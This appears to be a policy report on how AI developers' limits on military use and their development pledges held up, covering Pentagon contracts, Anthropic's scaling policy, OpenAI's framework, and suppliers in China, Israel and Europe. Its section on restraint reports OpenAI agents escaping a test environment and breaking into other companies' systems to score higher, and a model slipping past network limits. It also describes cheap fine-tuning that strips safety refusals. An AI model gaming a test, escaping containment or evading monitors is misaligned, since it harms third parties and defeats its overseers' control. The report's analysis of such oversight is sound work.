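A ban on some use of a model has little effect if nobody can detect a breach. What a developer can see depends mainly on who runs the model and the software around it.

| How the Pentagon gets the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Through the cloud, with the developer running the safeguards | Requests and answers, where secrecy rules allow | Block requests, update filters, end the contract |
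| Through an integrator | Whatever the integrator passes on | Ask questions and enforce its agreement with the integrator |
| On a closed network that others run | Normally nothing | Train refusals in beforehand, withhold later versions |
| As an open-weight model | Nothing | Set licence terms, with little chance of enforcing them |

#### Cloud deployment

OpenAI has the best chance of any developer of noticing a breach, since the company says it runs the safeguards itself and has security-cleared staff working alongside the military. Its contract amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government has redacted all of it, so the section could either give OpenAI a right to inspect records of use or limit what it can inspect. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not include those companies' classified-network agreements,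 which may contain one.

OpenAI has become more cautious in describing what it can see. In July it wrote of "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited". Governments have good reasons to keep secret operations from a supplier's staff, but a breach would do the most harm in those operations. In such cases the July principles rely on government officials for oversight, supplemented where necessary by records of use and automatic filters.

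Filters also produce false alarms. The Pentagon reported tens of millions of requests on GenAI.mil in its first five months. Suppose a classified system handles 5 million requests a month and 50 of them break the rules. A filter that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand would produce 45 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Staff would have to check nearly 170 alarms a day to find one or two real violations. They could manage that, but only if enough of them had the right clearance. A filter that checks one request at a time would also miss a surveillance project split into thousands of harmless-looking questions.

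An engineer at a military headquarters might notice something that a filter misses, but would normally see only the projects the military assigned them to. An engineer who told a journalist about a classified operation could go to prison. American law gives contractors' employees some protection if they report illegal conduct to Congress or an inspector general. It is less clear whether the law would protect someone who reported a use that was legal but broke OpenAI's contract.

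#### Integrators and closed networks

OpenAI's history shows how an intermediary can weaken a developer's limits. TechRadar reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon used the company's models in 2023, when OpenAI's policy still banned military use. The Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which was licensed to use OpenAI's technology and did not have to apply OpenAI's policy. OpenAI deleted the ban at least a few months after the reported use.

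The developer could ask an integrator for records of use, but may have no right to them. Asking can also harm the developer, as it did Anthropic after the Maduro raid.

Developers know even less about how their models are used on closed networks. Accounts differ on what Anthropic could see. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* in early March that Claude Gov had filters that could refuse requests outright and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor users' queries. The California court later found that Anthropic could neither refuse requests nor monitor queries, and its finding is more reliable because it had sworn evidence from both sides. The finding also supports OpenAI's claim to have better technical safeguards than Anthropic had, provided that OpenAI controls its safety stack.

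#### Open-weight models

Nvidia makes chips and also publishes open-weight models. Reflection, a start-up that plans to release such models, had not yet made any model public when the Pentagon chose it. Once the Pentagon has downloaded an open-weight model, the maker cannot see the requests sent to it, control the software around it, or take the model back.

Refusals trained into an open-weight model are also easy to remove. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish trained a Meta model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. This cost less than $200 and reduced the model's refusal rate to about 1% on two standard tests. A military laboratory could do the same with a newer model, so it would not need to ask a supplier for minimal refusal rates.

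#### After a breach

If OpenAI discovered a breach, it could try to end the agreement, but the contract's vague wording makes this risky. If it left because of the officer's question about embassy visitors and a court decided that the surveillance was "incidental", OpenAI could itself have broken the contract.

Blocking the request would be quicker, but it now also carries a legal risk because the D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's trained refusals as manipulation. OpenAI's legal position is probably stronger because its filters are part of a separate system that the Pentagon knowingly accepted, but the Pentagon had also accepted a contract containing Anthropic's limits.

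### What Congress has been told

Congress could in principle check what suppliers cannot, because some members and staff are cleared to read classified documents. Warren wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 and again on 6 July. By then, she says, the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about the contracts' content beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

In her July letter, she asks for the full text of all eight agreements, including changes either side proposed during the talks. She asks whether the Pentagon offered any of the companies terms it had refused Anthropic, and whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She also asks whether the Pentagon buys bulk location data and analyses it with AI, and whether it plans to change Directive 3000.09. The answers would settle most of the uncertainty in the two examples above.

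Warren asked for answers by 20 July, in unclassified form where possible. Whatever the Pentagon told her, it had not published the contracts by September, when The Intercept was still suing to get several of them. A single senator cannot force an answer, and Republicans, who had less reason to challenge the administration, controlled the committees that could issue a subpoena.

The usual public records are of little help. Poulson, a journalist who investigates military technology contracts, notes that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's main spending website. The administration has been phasing out anonymous access to a second database that covered many military AI contracts. The 2025 agreements were also too small to require advance notice to Congress.

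When The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for its exact contract language in March, the company sent only links to Altman's earlier statements. Members of Congress can ask the suppliers the same question, but Defense Daily reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests and work with it on them. A supplier that wanted to tell Congress about a breach would have to involve the administration it was accusing.

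## Do promises to limit AI development hold better than limits on military use?

Promises to limit AI development have not clearly held better than limits on military use. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models, although no customer is known to have asked it to. OpenAI, which had promised less, twice halted part of its training later that year after its models got out of their test environments.

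Promises to limit AI development are a useful comparison because companies face competitive pressure to break them, but keeping them usually doesn't put a military contract at risk. If companies abandon these promises about as readily as limits on military use, pressure from the Pentagon cannot be the main reason they break their commitments.

### Two attempts to keep score

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. It answered each from what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.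 Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Palantir scored 37% and Apple 13%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this. (Wang and colleagues give the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be the right one, since the other five companies got at most two marks out of three each, which caps the average at 21%.)

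A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and companies have good reasons not to publish security details. The commitment on labelling AI-made images and sound had the highest average score, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no models that generate either. More importantly, none of the eight commitments calls for holding back a model, so the scores measure openness and diligence rather than restraint.

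At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

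Stelling and colleagues graded the contents of the companies' frameworks against a demanding ideal, not the companies' conduct, so these scores do not mean that the companies broke most of their promises. Most companies say only that they "may consider" major steps like pausing development, or use similar phrases, which makes these commitments hard to break. It is also often unclear who would decide. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some had also weakened their frameworks over time without clearly justifying it.

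Under California's SB 53, a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size would hardly matter to a company as large as Anthropic. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

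Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Each level required stricter security and stronger safeguards than the one below. The company would test a model for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and it set the tests to give a warning somewhat before a model reached the dangerous level of ability.

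Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

In a footnote to its original policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". But if a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help in the defence, Anthropic would consult governments and might then loosen its rules substantially to go faster. The original promise therefore had an exception for national security, though it was much too narrow to cover ordinary rivalry with China.

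Anthropic kept one part of the policy when it was tested. In May 2025 it switched on its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, because it could no longer show convincingly that its models were of little use to someone making biological weapons. It says the cost was reasonable. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not have to choose between stopping and breaking its word. The policy version that took effect that month still committed Anthropic to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough.

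Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest requirements are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

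- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own are at least as good.

That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Pausing would put a developer at the greatest disadvantage in that situation, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

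In return, Anthropic promised more openness. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and have outsiders review some of these reports. Its board must explicitly approve any decision to go ahead that is justified largely by the risks other companies already create. Anthropic will also publish safety goals, though these "are not hard commitments". The new policy might well score higher than the old one in a study of public disclosure, even though it commits Anthropic to less restraint.

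Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call them safe, but passing did not prove them dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels alone. The research institute RAND, for example, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

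The first and third reasons don't justify dropping the pause. Anthropic had promised to stop in exactly the situation where it could not build the safeguards it needed. The real argument, given in the policy itself, is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. In a shorter version given to Business Insider and quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

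The argument is serious, but it could already have been made in 2023, when Anthropic wrote that other companies' behaviour was no excuse. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always allowed revisions approved by the board, and the company announced this one openly and explained it at length, whereas OpenAI had deleted its ban on military uses without telling anyone. But a promise to pause is supposed to bind a company when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic removed most of its own promise as that moment approached. Anthropic's website lists three further versions of the policy issued by 26 May.

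### Did the Pentagon dispute cause the revision?

No public evidence connects the new policy to Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei, although the policy took effect on the day he gave it. Anthropic does not mention the Pentagon or military customers among its reasons for the policy. The Pentagon's known demands were about how it could use Claude, not about when Anthropic might stop training a new model, so giving up the pause commitment would not have met any of them.

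The dispute had begun the previous September and a policy of this kind takes months to write, so the dates don't rule out some influence. There may also be an indirect connection, because the Trump administration, which was threatening Anthropic over its use limits, had also helped create the political climate that the company blamed for the revision. But the administration would have helped create that climate even without a dispute over Claude.

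In the same week, Anthropic's executives kept two use limits under a direct threat from the government and loosened a development commitment that nobody was threatening. Cost probably explains much of the difference. The government contracts were a tiny part of Anthropic's business, although the threatened blacklisting could have cost far more. A long pause in training could have lost the company its place among the leading developers, and with it most of its future revenue.

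### What if a competitor is less careful?

Other developers had also made their promises depend on competitors. Under OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). But The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase.

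Relaxing a safeguard that competitors lack makes some sense, because a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a toxin protects nobody if a competitor's model explains it for free. But standards could then fall everywhere, a little at a time. Stelling and colleagues found several companies that measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose each company may release a model that raises the existing risk by as much as 10%. If five companies in turn each raise it by the full 10%, the risk ends up 61% higher, though none of them has broken its own rule.

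Anthropic's two use limits had no such clause, so nothing in its policy released it from them when OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Restraint in practice

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. To score higher on a cybersecurity test, they had broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

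Then a second problem arose. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company did about both:

- Right after the break-in, it stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored this work case by case.
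- For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, on the latest models it meant to release.
- It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tried out its safeguards on smaller ones.
- It extended automatic monitoring, which uses roughly an extra 20% of the computing power needed to run the models being monitored.

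OpenAI says this brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its framework had promised safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, so by its own account the company kept a development commitment despite the burden. It went beyond the framework in some respects, but some training of Astra continued under the new controls.

The new safeguards soon failed in part. In September a research model found a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm and a staff member acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its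 teams to pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company used AI agents to search for other ways out, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training without live internet access. It also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what improvements would justify restoring wider access.

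OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. The company also now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI, though a company inventing a story of responsible conduct would probably have left out the two and a half hours. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since its agents had broken into other companies' systems and might have done so again while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The two-week pause and the September halt add up to less than four weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when each would end.

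Anthropic, which had made the more explicit promise to pause, did not join in. In August it said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was consistent even with its 2023 policy, which required a pause only if safeguards were inadequate, but outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's own judgement that they were adequate.

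Anthropic did slow down later. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic is also testing a rule that bars a newly trained model for 14 days from helping with research on its successor's capabilities. Amodei calls such measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them without breaking a promise.

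### Does military demand make it harder to slow down?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI backed the idea as a company and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

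The government that would coordinate limits on AI development is also a customer that wants new models quickly. In his January memo, Hegseth asked for the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

Amodei has tried to reconcile a slowdown with the national security case for speed. In September he proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, setting common standards among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian states. He insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he said some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

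In November Amodei set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them as risk assessments for every new frontier model, compulsory outside testing, permanent outside evaluators, a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, and power for regulators to block models whose abilities exceed their safeguards. The waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it.

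Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This is close to the Pentagon's warning against "unilateral disarmament". The two sides disagree mainly about how much the United States can slow down without losing its lead. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. He favours tighter controls on exports of advanced chips.

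The case against a short delay is weak for the armed forces' everyday use of AI, since the Pentagon's own delay in delivering ChatGPT to its staff was more than twice as long as Amodei's 90 days. The case is stronger for the race between countries, because the delays add up. If four successive models each wait 90 days, a developer loses about a year, which a Chinese competitor that does not wait could use to catch up. How much this matters depends on whether China would also slow down and on the size of the American lead, for which estimates differ. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, since his stated objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply. Others consider Amodei's proposals too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful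 for people to control.

#### Exemptions for military work

A promise to slow down would mean less if it exempted military projects. None of these documents explicitly exempts them, as far as the published texts and summaries show, but several leave room for an exemption.

Amodei's waiting period restricts using a new model to build the next one, with an exception only for safety work, so an army could still use the new model straight away for planning or cyber operations. The proposed law would apply to frontier companies, and it is not clear whether it would cover a model that a government trained itself.

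Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to give "trusted users" a model with reduced safeguards if other controls provided equivalent assurance. A military customer could presumably qualify. Version 3.0 of the policy requires risk reports on publicly deployed models and on some that Anthropic uses internally. Read literally, this requirement does not cover a model supplied only to the armed forces, such as Claude Gov. Anthropic may also black out parts of its reports to comply with national security restrictions. It does acknowledge in the policy that AI systems inside governments may one day have opportunities for dangerous sabotage, so it does not treat military use as harmless. OpenAI's August announcement makes no exception for government work.

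The Pentagon may not need an exemption from commitments to limit AI development, because most of them cover how companies train and release models, and the Pentagon buys finished models. Military demand makes a slowdown harder mainly because companies that want to slow down together need the government's help, and the government, as a customer, has reasons to oppose a slowdown.

### Which promises were kept?

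| Commitment | What tested it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards for more dangerous models | Claude's knowledge of biology, 2025 | Kept, at a cost Anthropic calls reasonable |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Growing competition, before a pause was due | Narrowed, February 2026 |
| OpenAI: safeguards while developing a Critical model | Astra, August 2026 | Kept at a cost, by OpenAI's account |
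| 16 companies: protect model weights | Unknown | Unknown for most, since 11 published too little to earn a mark |

The companies kept the promises they could fulfill alone and within a limited time. Anthropic needed nobody's agreement to build filters, and OpenAI could repair its test environments within weeks. A pause that lasts until adequate safeguards exist has no fixed end date, and Anthropic came to believe that some of those safeguards were more than any single company could achieve.

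Promises also seem to hold better when they have a clear trigger. OpenAI could not deny that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic spent months unsure whether its models had crossed a biological threshold, and although it took the cautious view, its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act. Precise wording protects a promise less than one might expect. The 2023 promise to pause was among the most explicit any developer had made, and Google's ban on weapons work was more explicit than the principles that replaced it.

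Anthropic's two use limits have most of the features of the promises that survived. The company could keep them by saying no, without waiting for a competitor or interpreting an ambiguous test. There are only a few cases, and companies have more reason to publicise a pause than a decision to carry on. But these cases suggest that a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days would be easier to keep than an open-ended pause. It would also protect less, because it would end on schedule even if the safeguards were not ready, unless a regulator could extend it.

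## Do the same pressures work in other countries?

Armed forces outside the United States also tend to get AI on their own terms, whatever limits its suppliers have published. China's army uses models from DeepSeek, a developer whose licence once prohibited all military use. Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon reportedly prevents them from cutting off service even if Israel breaks their rules. The main exception is Microsoft, which in September 2025 stopped an Israeli intelligence unit from using some of its services. Israel could switch to other suppliers, but it had far less power over Microsoft than the Pentagon has over Anthropic.

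### China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its unclassified tenders and contract awards, so outsiders can study how it buys AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analyses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The notices list 1,560 winners, 338 of which won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of these repeat winners were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. But state-owned companies and institutions with long ties to the military made up 11 of the top 15 winners.

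Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China’s army to rival the US* reports that nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts. If each contract had one winner, that is nearly half of the contracts that went to repeat winners. South China Morning Post's *China’s growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* describes one such deal, for a complete combat system from a drone maker in Chengdu. The PLA therefore has plenty of suppliers to choose from, though these figures count contracts, not money, and exclude classified work. They also depend on what counts as AI. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) searched more than 850,000 procurement records since 2020 for two Chinese words meaning roughly "smart" and "intelligence", and found only 1,617 tenders.

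In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted AI for everything from intelligence to targeting, including drone swarms, deepfake tools and systems that make decisions by themselves. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines. Probasco and her colleagues conclude that China's fast purchasing should encourage the United States to reform its own.

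DeepSeek's early models had an unusually strict limit on use. Their licence (DeepSeek, 2023) listed "For military use in any way" among the forbidden purposes, and anyone who passed a model on had to pass on the ban too. The company dropped these terms in 2025. In January it released R1 under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence that allows any use. In March, DeepSeek (2025) announced that a new version of its V3 model would have the same licence. The announcement covered the change in one line and did not mention military use.

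There is no public evidence that the PLA asked for this. DeepSeek wanted software developers to use its models, and they like the MIT License because it is short and familiar. But a Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's competing model, Qwen. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's AI. Neither company answered Reuters' questions, and the reporters could not verify all the tenders collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a research group. Tenders also show only what an army wants, which may be more than it gets.

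Keeping the ban would probably have made little difference. To enforce the old licence, DeepSeek would have had to sue in Hangzhou, under Chinese law, over a use it could not observe because its models are open-weight. A 2017 Chinese law also requires companies to support the state's intelligence work. The PLA can also use DeepSeek's models without dealing with DeepSeek, because other companies install them. One of these, a private firm called 100 Trust, won some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts. The PLA has since barred 100 Trust from bidding for a year because it falsified documents, so the PLA can evidently be strict with suppliers over ordinary misconduct.

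Few Chinese suppliers are known to have published limits on military use. Unitree signed the robot makers' letter, but soldiers armed its robots. No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the army. Some may have refused privately, but a Chinese newspaper would be unlikely to report it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

From 2022, Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, stored intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a Guardian report. People in the unit described their ambition as "A million calls an hour". *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026) reports that Israeli intelligence sources said the archive had helped them prepare airstrikes.

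Microsoft's standard terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, but the company did not notice the breach at first. In May 2025, after staff complained about its work for Israel, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no violation. It warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. This limit does not explain why it missed the archive, which was in its own data centre.

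A better explanation is that Microsoft does not look at what customers store. Its Israeli office may also have told headquarters too little. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that a later internal investigation accused the office of not being fully open about how Israel's defence ministry used Microsoft's systems.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications revealed the archive, and Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators read Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages, but still did not open the ministry's files. The records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper because its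 sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy promises to the customer. A cloud company can easily tell that a customer is storing thousands of terabytes, because it charges for them, but Microsoft learned what the data was only through leaks from people who knew the project.

On 25 September, 50 days after the story appeared, Microsoft said it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services. By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands, within days of the story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not comment. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli officials who said that the unit had backed up its data and that the military's operations had not suffered, though officials would be unlikely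 to admit such damage.

Much of Microsoft's work for the ministry continued, including office software, cybersecurity, other cloud services and AI translation. AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that Microsoft would not say how it would stop the surveillance from moving to the military's other Azure accounts. In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that the company had still not said exactly which services it had suspended (EFF).

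Microsoft did suffer consequences. Globes estimates that Israeli defence units have moved a significant part of their cloud work from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026, probably on a smaller scale. The head of Microsoft Israel and several managers have left.

In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft promised an anonymous way for staff to report misuse and stricter checks before it signs national security contracts. It will also review how it supervises employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. That could matter a good deal, because these employees may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell their managers.

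Microsoft enforced its limit at a cost, but only after the unit had been breaking it for about three years, and the surveillance may have moved to Amazon. Microsoft also had reasons to act that had little to do with principle. Its staff were protesting, investors were asking questions, and it kept the data in Europe, where privacy law is strict.

Berger thinks technology companies can be a useful check on surveillance because courts often defer to governments on national security. But he also expects that if companies cut off armies more often, armies will avoid foreign suppliers or demand contracts that forbid such cutoffs.

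### Project Nimbus

Israel had obtained such a contract four years earlier, in 2021, when Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. According to earlier Guardian reporting, summarised in 444.hu's *Guardian* (2026), the companies may not restrict or suspend Israel's access even if it breaches their terms. If the calls did go to Amazon, Israel moved them from a supplier that could cut off its access to one that had apparently given up that right.

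Google has repeatedly said that its ordinary terms of service, which forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury, apply to Nimbus. *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (The Intercept, 2024) cites Israeli contract documents that contradict this. Under these documents, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply, and the government "may make any use of any service" in the suppliers' catalogue. The documents also rule out any restriction, including "permitted use" rules, on a marketplace of third-party software. Israel keeps the adjusted terms secret, so they may still contain some limits. But Google knew before it bid that it would have little control, because one of its lawyers had warned executives in December 2020 that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" that Israel could change by itself.

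Competition was one argument made inside Google for helping Israel's military. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, an employee pressed the company to give Israel's defence ministry more access to its AI tools and warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*. Google fired more than 50 employees over protests against Nimbus, citing disruptive behaviour.

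In July 2024, someone with an Israeli military email address asked for help in getting Gemini to recognise drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial pictures. Google's AI principles still ruled out weapons work at the time, and a former employee later complained to American financial regulators that the company had broken them. Kıbrıs Manşet's *Eski çalışanı, Google'ı İsrailli bir şirkete destek vererek yapay zeka ilkelerinin ihlaliyle*, a Turkish-language article on the complaint, reports that Google's staff made technical suggestions and ran internal tests. Google says it gave a standard answer to a general question and that the requester's account hardly used its AI services.

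In November 2026 The Guardian reported a larger case at Amazon. In early 2024, an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to analyse Palestinians' faces with Rekognition, its image recognition service. Amazon replied that it cannot see exactly what customers do with its cloud. That is a poor defence here because, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026), the department had told Amazon what it planned. The report does not connect the photographs to any particular arrest or airstrike, and the military also used Rekognition to look for Israeli hostages. Even if Amazon had objected, its contract might have left it few ways to act.

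### Europe

Europe's best-known military AI company, Helsing, has never had to choose between civilian and military customers. Three founders set it up in Munich in 2021 to supply armed forces, and it now makes strike drones as well as software. Its main published limit is that it sells only to democracies. This limit is easy to keep while European governments are rearming, and the German government must license weapons exports anyway. The promise would matter more if an existing customer became less democratic, because Helsing would have to decide whether the country still qualified.

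Helsing also promises human control. When it launched its HX-2 drone in December 2024, it said the drone could find and attack targets without a continuous data link, and that a person would stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. A person in the loop approves an attack, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. Nobody can stop a drone after the enemy has jammed its link, so the promise can then only mean that someone had already approved the target or the conditions for attacking it. The promise might permit much the same weapons as OpenAI's July principles.

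Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is more like the American developers in that it makes general-purpose models, mainly for businesses. In February 2025 it announced that it would develop AI with Helsing for defence systems, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Mistral is not known to have set military limits like Anthropic's. It publishes many of its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits any use, including military use.

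In theory, Mistral has more bargaining power than any single American developer. France wants a European supplier, and no other European company makes general-purpose models of similar quality. But Mistral attracts European customers largely because Washington cannot control it. If it withheld a model from the French army over a disputed use, it would look as unreliable as the foreign companies it hopes to replace. The army could also keep using the models Mistral has already published.

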